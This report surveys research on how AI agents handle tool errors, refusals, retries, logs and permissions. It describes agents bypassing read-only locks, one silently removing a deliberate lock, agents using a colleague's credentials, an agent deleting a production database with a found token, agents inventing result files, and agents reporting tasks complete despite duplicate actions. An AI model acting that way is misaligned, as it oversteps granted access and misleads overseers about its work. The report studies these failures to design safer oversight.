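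The finding that describing the broken rule helps is better supported. It raised success by 30 to 50 percentage points over the generic error, and the gain was significant for all three models. The gain did not carry over to a second API, which handled refunds and billing disputes. There, agents solved 45.6 percent of tasks with generic errors, 47.8 percent with plain-English descriptions of the broken rule, and 100 percent with structured errors. Canedo's team wrote both the billing rules and the suggested fixes, and they treat the perfect score as a sign that the method transfers to another subject, not as a better estimate of its effect.

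Every recipe task had a solution, so these results cannot show whether better errors help an agent recognize when to give up. Canedo proposes, but did not test, a separate type of response for impossible requests that tells the agent no recovery is available.

### Where the agent reads the error

Woo and colleagues included errors that should end the attempt. They wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind of error except the ambiguous kind, and put the same sentences in different places. For unrecoverable errors, they told the model that neither a retry nor new arguments would help, and instructed it to tell the user what had happened. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

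When the error stayed in the tool's output, as it normally does, and came without guidance, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37 percent of temporary failures. They did much better when the researchers removed the failed call from the context and described the failure in a note attached to the user's request. But two Llama models then no longer obeyed refusals. Llama-3.3-70B had stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors when the error stayed in the tool's output. With the failed call removed, it stopped after 2 percent, although the researchers had written in the note that retrying was useless. When they kept the failed call in the context and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

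Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model and tested it on two benchmarks with deliberate tool failures. On ToolMaze, it raised success on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Much of the gain came from tasks with temporary faults. On one set of these, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3 to 43 percent. On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks, there was no measurable gain (the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points), perhaps because correcting one step isn't enough to change how a long task ends.

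The software also had to classify each error from its wording, and it gave the correct guidance for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the type of each fault did 17 to 19 points better still, even though it put the guidance in the tool's output, where guidance is usually less effective. Tools often have this information, which is a good reason for them to include the type of error in their messages.

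The result most relevant to oversight comes from a small test in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write a result file. When the service refused access, the agent with the added guidance made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file in all 12 runs. Without the guidance, the agent using Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests, reported the problem in four of six runs and wrote a result file in two. With Qwen3-32B, it made an average of 3.8 requests, reported the problem in three of six runs and wrote a file in three. It must have invented the contents of these files. The exact rates mean little with so few runs, but the difference in behaviour is large.

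Other small models also invent results after a failure. *When the Database Fails* (2026) studied how dialogue agents from six model families behaved after their database stopped working properly. Instructions for a guided retry reduced invented answers by 42 to 50 percent, but the agents still gave them in 6 to 37 percent of cases. An invented answer is arguably worse than an error, because a user who receives a made-up booking or file has no reason to suspect that anything failed.

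### When a retry repeats the action

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the request times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the service never received the request, made the charge but lost the connection before replying, or is still processing it. In the last two cases, a retry can charge the customer twice.

For the backup tool, the risk of retrying depends on the command. An agent can safely repeat a command to delete the backup `orders-2026-11-01`, because the second call finds nothing to delete. Repeating a command to delete the oldest backup may delete a second one, because a different backup is the oldest after the first deletion. When a command that changes something times out, the change may already have been made, even though the error looks temporary. Woo and colleagues therefore warn against using their retry guidance for such commands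 unless the system prevents duplicates or the harness has checked what the first attempt did.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action that has already succeeded, using simulated services for payments, email, software deployment and other work. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the reply timed out, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent.

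But when the original request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs. A better model cannot solve this by checking more carefully, because a request that will take effect later looks exactly like one that has failed. Waiting before checking works only if someone knows the longest possible delay. In a test with unpredictable delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16 percent of runs.

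The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made every such action in the simulated services accept a key, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents used the keys in 98 percent of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. The harness could prevent both mistakes by assigning the keys itself.

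Agents reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so someone reading the final report would rarely learn of the duplicate. Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check what had happened. In those cases the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13 percent of actions, compared with about 30 percent when they could check. An incomplete check can be worse than none if the agent relies on it instead of asking someone who can find out what happened.

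### How agents respond to refusals

An agent is usually being useful when it works around a fault, but if the error is a refusal, the agent may be doing something that somebody has forbidden. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this behavior in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, using 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had another model continue it by writing the user's messages and the tools' replies. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro got around the restriction in 87 to 94 percent of runs.

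A read-only error doesn't show whether a file was locked deliberately or by accident. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any run, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. The first two models had evidently treated the lock as an obstacle unless told it was deliberate. But in one run without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as deliberate protection, removed it anyway and never told the user.

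In another scenario, the service rejected the agent's own credentials while a colleague's were stored nearby. The models used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. This may underestimate how often agents use credentials they find, because in some runs the agent never came across the colleague's.

Developers have reported similar behaviour outside tests. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding a user's authorization to keep a task running, and Anthropic's account of rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions. Both companies found these cases by monitoring internal use. The cases don't establish how often the behaviour occurs.

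In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the restrictions hold. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on programming tasks, first without restrictions and then with limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. The operating system enforced the limits, and agents encountered them only as ordinary errors. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the limits, success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. Agents hardly ever gave up sooner, as the share of runs that failed after an unusually short time rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution.

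It was often legitimate for the agents to keep trying, because a permitted solution existed and they could not tell which errors reflected a policy. But this was expensive, as the cost per task rose for every combination, by as much as 167 percent. Runs that encountered the network restrictions averaged 10.5 blocked attempts. A message that identified the restriction might have saved some of this effort, but the study did not compare different messages.

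Agents also sometimes stop when a message tells them not to proceed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents behind a program that rejected forbidden requests. In all 15 runs of one scenario, where the route to the goal was blocked, the agents stopped and reported the refusal. In another scenario, one agent sent seven forbidden requests before it reported that the action needed confirmation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) gave agents working credentials for a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out. Some Claude Code agents withdrew even when their prompt claimed that the owner had authorized the work, because they considered the server's notice more authoritative.

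These studies differ too much for their rates to be comparable, but the agents that stopped had generally received an explicit prohibition, while those that carried on had often received only a technical error.

### Repair advice next to a refusal

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of an error affects whether an agent works around it. In each of 43 scenarios, a tool call failed and a different tool could have achieved the same result. The error described either a technical fault or a denial by policy, and everything else stayed the same. All nine models switched tools less often after a denial (3 to 30 percent of runs) than after a fault (17 to 67 percent). An error with no stated reason had about the same effect as a fault, so a system that refuses a request without explaining why makes a workaround more likely than one that cites a policy.

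The researchers then added a sentence of repair advice that mentioned the other tool. This is good practice after a fault, but when the same sentence accompanied a denial, seven of the nine models achieved the forbidden result in 46 to 100 percent of runs. They were no more careful when the action was dangerous. The other two models mostly ignored the advice, but they also recovered from fewer genuine faults. The models tested were inexpensive, and some had their reasoning switched off, so more capable agents may do better.

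Nobody in these scenarios was trying to attack the agent, although an attacker could write similar advice on purpose. Lian and colleagues also found such advice in real denial messages. They collected 403 different messages from public settings files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and at least 62 pointed to another way to continue. Most of that advice was harmless, such as a suggestion to edit a template instead of a file containing secrets, but some accompanied security restrictions.

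When denial messages stopped offering advice but fault messages still did, four of the models completed forbidden high-risk actions 18 percent of the time, down from 63 percent. Recovery from faults barely changed, falling from 83 to 82 percent. Putting the denial in clearly labelled fields helped less. In the remaining 18 percent of cases, agents found the other tool without help, so careful wording cannot replace a permission rule that covers every route to the forbidden result.

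The suggested fixes that Canedo recommends are therefore useful for errors the agent can fix but risky for refusals. The `permission_denied` error in the backup example reflects this distinction because it only suggests asking the account owner and doesn't mention another way to delete a backup.

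## Do structured logs show people what an agent did?

A structured log can show people which tool calls an agent made, what it sent and what came back. It usually covers far more of the work than the agent's final report. However, it cannot show unrecorded calls, and people often miss errors even when reading a detailed trace. How much a log helps depends largely on which fields it keeps and which program writes it.

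### The record of one tool call

In a structured log, each action has an entry with fixed fields that a program can search and check. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has just deleted the two old backups of `orders`. A useful record of that call might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:14:07Z",
  "trace_id": "task-881",
  "parent_id": "model-request-3",
  "call_id": "call-3",
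  "agent": "ops-agent/3.2",
  "on_behalf_of": "user:maria",
  "tool": "backups delete",
  "arguments_requested": {"database": "orders", "older_than": "30d"},
  "arguments_executed": {"database": "orders", "created_before": "2026-11-05"},
  "approval": {
    "by": "user:maria",
    "time": "2026-12-05T09:13:58Z",
    "covers": {"database": "orders", "created_before": "2026-11-05"}
  },
  "result": {
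    "status": "ok",
    "deleted": ["orders-2026-11-01", "orders-2026-10-25"]
  }
}
```

The two sets of arguments differ because the harness converted "older than 30 days" into a date before running the command. Without the second set, someone reading the log in March would have to work out which backups the December command covered. Keeping both sets also helps locate mistakes. If the model's arguments specified 30 days and the command ran with 3, the fault is in the harness.

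The approval field records what Maria approved and when. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one as one of the problems an audit of agents must handle. Here a program can find such a mismatch by comparing two fields. The result names the deleted backups, so anyone who needs to restore them knows which ones to look for.

All the records from one task share a `trace_id`, and `parent_id` identifies the step that led to each call. Software can use these fields to assemble a trace of the whole task:

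```
task-881: free space on the server
  model request 1
    backups list orders                 ok, 6 backups
  model request 2
    backups delete orders --dry-run     ok, would delete 2
  model request 3
    backups delete orders               ok, deleted 2
  model request 4
    final reply to Maria
```

This trace shows that the agent looked before it deleted. A trace can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the last step. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that a run can end with a correct, harmless answer even though the agent used resources without permission or information reached the wrong agent along the way.

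### Shared formats and legal duties

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardizes how programs record their activity. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each model request or tool call is a "span", a timed entry in a trace. As of April 2026, the span for a tool call had fields for the tool's name, description and type, the kind of error if the call failed, and an identifier that links the model's request to the tool's reply.

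The format also has fields for the arguments and the result, but software fills them in only if its operator opts in, because their contents can be sensitive and large. By default, a log would therefore show that the agent ran `backups delete` successfully, but not which database it affected. The format gives a tool call only one field for arguments, and none for an approval or for the person the agent acts for. A company that wants the full record above has to add the missing fields itself.

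OpenTelemetry labels these conventions "Development", which means they may still change. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, the project has since moved them to a separate repository and kept the label. TrueFoundry adds that two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

Other standards are also unfinished. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum audit record has seven fields, which include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does ask for those arguments in its guidance. Zhao also notes that in September 2026 an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970,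 was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation that postponed the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly so that companies would have the necessary standards before the requirements apply.

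Whether Article 12's record-keeping duty covers an agent depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that deletes old backups will usually fall outside it. Zhao observes that even for agents the duty covers, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular question about what the agent did.

### What step logs can reveal

Step logs greatly changed the results of one large evaluation. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) re-scored 33,583 runs in which 13 agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Researchers often score such runs by comparing the final answer with a stored reference. Here the references only described the task ("Event deleted"), so an agent could match one without doing anything.

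Gurram instead wrote a program that used the step logs to check which tools the agent had called, which arguments had actually run, what had changed as a result, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct tool output. Because most of the simulated tools always gave the same output for the same arguments, the program could calculate the correct output. On 306 tasks, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4 percent when a simple text match compared its answers with the references, and 5.6 percent when the program checked the logs. In 94 percent of those runs, the model had not executed any tool.

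To measure how errors carry forward, Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. Gurram made the change after the model wrote the call and before the tool ran. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4 percent without the change to 74.5 percent with it. When three language models judged the same answers against the references, the measured rise was only 2.5 points.

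In 286 of the pairs, the agent succeeded without the change and failed with it. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The logs held both the arguments the model had written and the arguments that ran, and in 152 of the 157 cases the model had written the correct ones. If the logs had held only one set, an investigator would probably have blamed the model for Gurram's change.

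The logs also showed that agents reported tool results without having executed a call in 0 to 42.5 percent of the runs with a planted error, depending on the model. In 462 of the proprietary models' 469 runs without an executed call, the logs showed that the model had written a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness had accepted the answer without running the call. A harness that rejected such answers would probably prevent most of these invented results, so the rates reflect this harness as much as the models.

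For 12,673 runs, all by models with downloadable weights, only the final answer and the number of steps had survived. Gurram could not check which tools those agents had called, with what arguments, or what had changed, and so left these runs out when measuring carried-forward errors. The program could check only the values in the answers, and only for some tasks that read data without changing it. This check is easier to pass than the full one. When Gurram applied both to 1,040 runs with full logs, the answer check accepted 49.4 percent and the full check 41.5 percent. The difference is made up of runs that had an acceptable answer but a fault somewhere in the steps.

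Gurram calculated the correct tool output, but companies can seldom do this for real tools because inboxes and databases change. They can still see from a log whether the agent called a tool and what it asked for. Solozobov (2026) warns in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* that identical safety test scores can rest on very different evidence, and proposes measuring how much of each run someone can reconstruct.

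### The log and the agent's own report

Many developers read the agent's closing message and check parts of the work instead of reading the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the type of each action.

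These figures show that a reader who relies on the report has no information about most of what the agent did. The reports were not necessarily misleading, because even a good summary leaves out most file reads and searches. They covered about the same share of the work whether or not a person later had to correct it, so low coverage did not indicate that the work would need correction. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent did.

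Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the reports made false claims, by having a language model check each claim against the log. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. Because of this disagreement, they drew no conclusions about false claims. It is also a reason to test a model before having it review another model's logs.

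### Missing and altered entries

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the program wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every action. Most technical protections address integrity. In a common method, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

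*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a hash chain off the machine where the agent runs. Someone with full control of the log could still edit it and recalculate the whole chain, and only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. The system can also erase the stored contents of old entries without breaking the chain, which eases a conflict between auditing and privacy. Logs collect sensitive material, and logging tools can themselves leak data, as Hu, Fan and colleagues showed in *Log-To-Leak* (2026).

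A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents another tamper-evident system and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder protects only the events that reach it. Events can easily bypass a recorder. For example, earlier tests showed that agents given an MCP server often use the shell instead, and a log attached only to the server would miss that work.

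Zhao illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, passes every integrity check and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it did not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Without the gateway's record, nobody would know there was anything to investigate.

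Zhao also gives a short proof that the agent's own log cannot settle the matter. Two histories of the same month could differ only in one unapproved email, which the agent sent in the second but left out of its log. The two logs would be identical, including their signatures, so any test that reads only the log must return the same result for both. A test that is never wrong must therefore leave the question open. An auditor can disprove a claim about every action with one confirmed exception, but supporting it requires a record that the agent and its operators do not write, such as the gateway's.

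The same applies to approvals. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of permission to send it. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy despite the logged confirmation. If the harness wrote the approval in the backup record above, that approval shows only that the harness recorded a confirmation under Maria's account. Even a genuine permission would not show what Maria understood when she gave it.

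Current agent software rarely provides a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness was the only program writing the record of a run. The researchers then ran five harnesses on 14 tasks and asked language models and a panel of people to investigate the runs from those records. The best readers named what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, which is good evidence that such logs help diagnose ordinary failures. But even the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations, and the two readers that named the most faults could not tell what a harness had left out.

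The researchers also kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing it with the harness's record showed what that record had omitted or added. Zhao also cites their finding that a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and false additions, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

For the backup tool, the storage service could keep the second record. If a deletion appeared only in the service's record, either the agent's log was incomplete or someone else had deleted the backup. If it appeared only in the agent's log, either the agent had reported a deletion that did not happen or the service had lost an entry.

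### Commands, effects and reasons

A tool call record contains a command and the tool's reply, and the reply may be wrong about the effect. A terminal session, also readable as a record, has the same limitation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, the cart now held three items, and the participant believed this. The agent had added only two.

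A call that times out can also be logged as failed but take effect later. A log is more informative if the agent or harness checks the state after a call and records that too. In the backup example, this would mean listing the backups again after the deletion.

Logs contain little information about why an agent acted. Only 11.5 percent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any of the model's reasoning. The passages had a median length of 40 characters, which suggests they were summaries. Longer passages would not necessarily solve the problem, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. A record of everything in the model's context would at least show an investigator what information the agent had when it acted. But this material is bulky and sensitive, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave it out by default.

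### Whether people can use the logs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its steps, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company. In the first, many participants found the display too long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

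In the second study, participants saw shorter displays. They recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

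The third study compared the original display with one that linked the requirements and assumptions to the detailed steps. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 percent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. They found errors in 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display was based on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

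*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, also found that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only general checks that could not expose the defect. Others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it, so more logging would not have helped them. These findings come from controlled experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on how people oversee AI in their everyday work is only beginning.

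Structured logs are probably most useful when a program searches them first and gives people a short list to examine. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, a search for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder, matched 1,148 of 355,942 tool calls, or about one for every five sessions. A person could realistically review that many. But such a search finds only the commands its author thought to include, and it would miss a deletion inside a script that the agent wrote and then ran under a harmless name.

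## Can software limit or undo what an agent does?

Software can prevent many harmful actions and reverse many others, but it offers little protection when permissions are broad. The credentials that agents use and the rules that people write for them often grant broad permissions. Software also cannot undo some effects, such as those of a message that someone has already read.

The usual principle for setting limits is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that reports on old backups of `orders` needs permission to read the list of backups and nothing else. *Aletheia* (2026) turns the principle into a test for the permissions that an instruction file requests. It removes one permission and runs the same task again. If the task still succeeds, the permission was unnecessary for that task, though other tasks may need it. People give agents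 such varied work that the smallest sufficient set of permissions is hard to know in advance.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the agent had decided to fix a problem by deleting and recreating a storage volume. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also worked for every other operation in the API of its hosting company, Railway.

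### A shell or a list of operations

An agent that uses a command line normally runs under the account of the person who started it. Unless restricted, it can read every file that person can read and use any credentials in those files. A service can instead offer the agent a fixed list of operations. If the list contains "list backups" but not "delete backup", the agent cannot delete a backup through that service, however it words the request.

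*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, by Malik, Talasu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), compares MCP with the CLI on 14 points and prefers MCP on nine and the CLI on three. It argues that shell access is all or nothing, whereas an MCP server can set permissions for each tool, user and resource. A server can also keep passwords and keys hidden from the agent and return only results, while an agent in a shell can see any that are stored in its environment. In its view, a mistake made through a server can affect only what the server's operations cover, but one made in a shell can affect anything the user can change.

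Malik and colleagues use a production database as their main example. An agent with an administrator's password and a command-line client can look up the customers in one region, but it can also delete the customer table. An MCP server can limit the agent to queries that read data. They recommend the command line for local files and builds, and MCP for production data, outside services and anything that several users share.

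The paper reports no experiment, and its conclusions depend largely on its assumptions. It compares an unrestricted shell, which it calls "CLI", with a properly configured server, which it calls "MCP". Malik and colleagues conclude that the command line's risks are inherent, while MCP's depend on how it is operated. But a company can run the shell under a separate account, with a token that grants limited permissions, inside a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. They also write that a CLI does not support human approval, although common harnesses can ask a person before running a shell command. In the database example, the read-only setting is an argument in the model's own call, so it protects the data only if the server enforces it regardless of what the model writes.

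Many MCP servers do not appear to follow the principle of least privilege. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public servers that connect agents to databases, comparing the permissions that each server's documentation requests with the database operations in its code. Of these servers, 81.5 percent requested more permissions than their code appeared to need. Forty-seven requested full administrative rights, although the code of 31 of those only read and added data. The published code of 18.1 percent of the servers also contained a working credential.

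This comparison does not show which permissions users granted, and it leaves out queries that a server composes while running. But the researchers also ran a demonstration in which they gave a reporting server an administrator's credential, and manipulated input led the agent to choose a destructive operation. The database deleted a table of user data because it could check only whether the credential was valid, not whether the server was meant only to read data.

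Ma and colleagues consider it a strong defence to give each server its own database account with minimal rights. For servers that share an account, they built a program that identifies which server sent a query and blocks the query if it exceeds that server's role (read, write or administer). The program added 28 millionths of a second to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6 percent. It cannot limit which tables a read-only server can read, so the database's own rules still have to do that.

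A declared operation can also run system commands, as a shell does. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools on internet-facing MCP servers that ran system commands and required no authentication. According to *MCP-38* (2026), MCP servers often run with all the privileges of the user who hosts them. An agent connected to such a server may have as much power as one with a terminal.

### Credentials for agents

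Whichever interface an agent uses, the service behind it checks a credential to decide what to allow. A narrow credential works only for certain operations or resources. A short-lived one expires soon after the service issues it, so a copy forgotten in a file or log stops working.

A token limited to web domains could not have deleted the PocketOS database, and one that lasted an hour would probably have expired long before the agent found it. But a short lifetime does not help while the token is valid, and deleting a database takes seconds. Narrow permissions therefore matter more for an agent that makes mistakes, while a short lifetime mainly protects against lost and stolen tokens.

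The service determines how narrow a credential can be. The `backups:delete` permission in the invented example covers recent backups as well as old ones. To enforce the thirty-day limit, the storage service would have to offer a permission with an age condition, or prevent anyone from deleting the four newest backups.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers. About 41 percent required no credential, 29 percent used fixed tokens or keys, and the remaining 30 percent used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program stated permissions without giving it a password. Some of the open servers may offer only public information, but the study found that others could expose sensitive data. OAuth does not guarantee narrow access, since a program can request every permission at once.

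Railway's write-up of the PocketOS case, by Abdelwahab, describes four levels of API access, from the whole account down to narrower scopes. The company is also improving how it presents these scopes to users, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*. For agents, it now has an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to consent to a limited scope, so no long-lived token has to be stored on disk.

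### How explicit rules become broad

A harness's permission rules start out explicit, but people who keep seeing the same approval prompt tend to write a rule that stops it, and that rule often covers much more than the command that triggered the prompt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Five percent of active users allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed a scripting language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had therefore let the agent run almost any code. That month, 25 percent of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

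Permission to run a scripting language is broader than it looks. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with `python`, and Python runs whatever instructions the agent gives it. A script can delete files, contact a website or start other programs, but the harness checks only that the command begins with an approved word. Suppose a user's rules also require approval for `backups delete`. A Python script that sends the same request to the storage service will not trigger that rule. If the agent can read the token, only the token's limits or a sandbox will stop the script.

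Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated approval mode that sets such rules aside, so it had an interest in showing that they work badly. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer broad rules in shared configuration files. It examined 2,660 public code repositories with agent setups and found that 2.5 percent had settings that allowed arbitrary code to run. The share was 12.6 percent among repositories with settings files or hooks, which are scripts that a harness runs automatically. The two results are compatible, since developers may well keep their broadest rules in personal settings and publish more cautious ones for colleagues.

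Kapner and colleagues also found that they had misread one kind of rule. The `find` command searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on each result, so they had counted a rule allowing `find` as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, its rules exclude those uses, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. The same rule may mean something else in another harness, so a reader cannot tell what a rule permits from its text alone.

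*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) similarly notes that a command that appears only to read may run a program. Among the harnesses tested, those with a mode that skips all approval prompts also removed the sandbox in that mode. A safer design would skip the prompts but keep the sandbox and any absolute prohibitions, so that a user tired of being asked would lose less protection.

### Rules that users write in advance

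People might choose better rules if the rules described consequences rather than commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the day's task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

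| Condition | How decisions were made | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions | 60% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | A model allowed eight actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant | 54% | 10.0 |
| Policy | The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information | 40% | 10.9 |

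The policy condition blocked the least. Its 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreaching actions, and 148 went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The difference between this condition and the one where participants approved each action was statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was no longer significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

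Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so decided only 26 in advance (10 "allow" and 16 "never"). The "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions but also blocked 11 that the task required. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and no necessary ones, but participants could not know this when they chose, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

People in the policy condition then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 and 46 percent in the other two conditions. The reason for this is less clear. The groups are not quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompt. People may also have wanted some of the actions labeled "overreaching". For example, all 31 policy participants who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

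Nobody's real money or data was at stake, and Yan added participants to the policy condition after randomized recruitment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The four categories were also broad. "Never send messages" is impractical for most people, but a narrower rule such as "never message someone new without asking" might be practical. The experiment is therefore better evidence about these categories than about advance rules in general.

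Software must also recognize which tools a rule covers. Yan had a language model sort tools by the consequences of using them, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation, a "never" rule for each kind of action missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Yan does not consider this reliable enough to be the only barrier.

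### How agents damage files

The weaknesses of these rules also appear in records of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports about 13 harnesses from February 2024 to March 2026. Only 158 of them involve confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing damage. An agent labelled the reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

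They found three overlapping sources of trouble:

- *The model* contributed to 168 reports. Most often it did the wrong thing, for example deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In other cases it ignored an instruction, or the harness had removed the instruction from the context to save space.
- *The harness* contributed to 218. Limits on its built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands, so an agent that could not delete a file with the tool could use `rm`. Filters on shell commands check the text of a command and not its effect, and many different commands delete a file. Sandboxes blocked legitimate work, which led users to switch them off, and still let agents destroy files inside them.
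- *The user* contributed to 105, usually by having approved everything in advance. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could not have worked out from the text.

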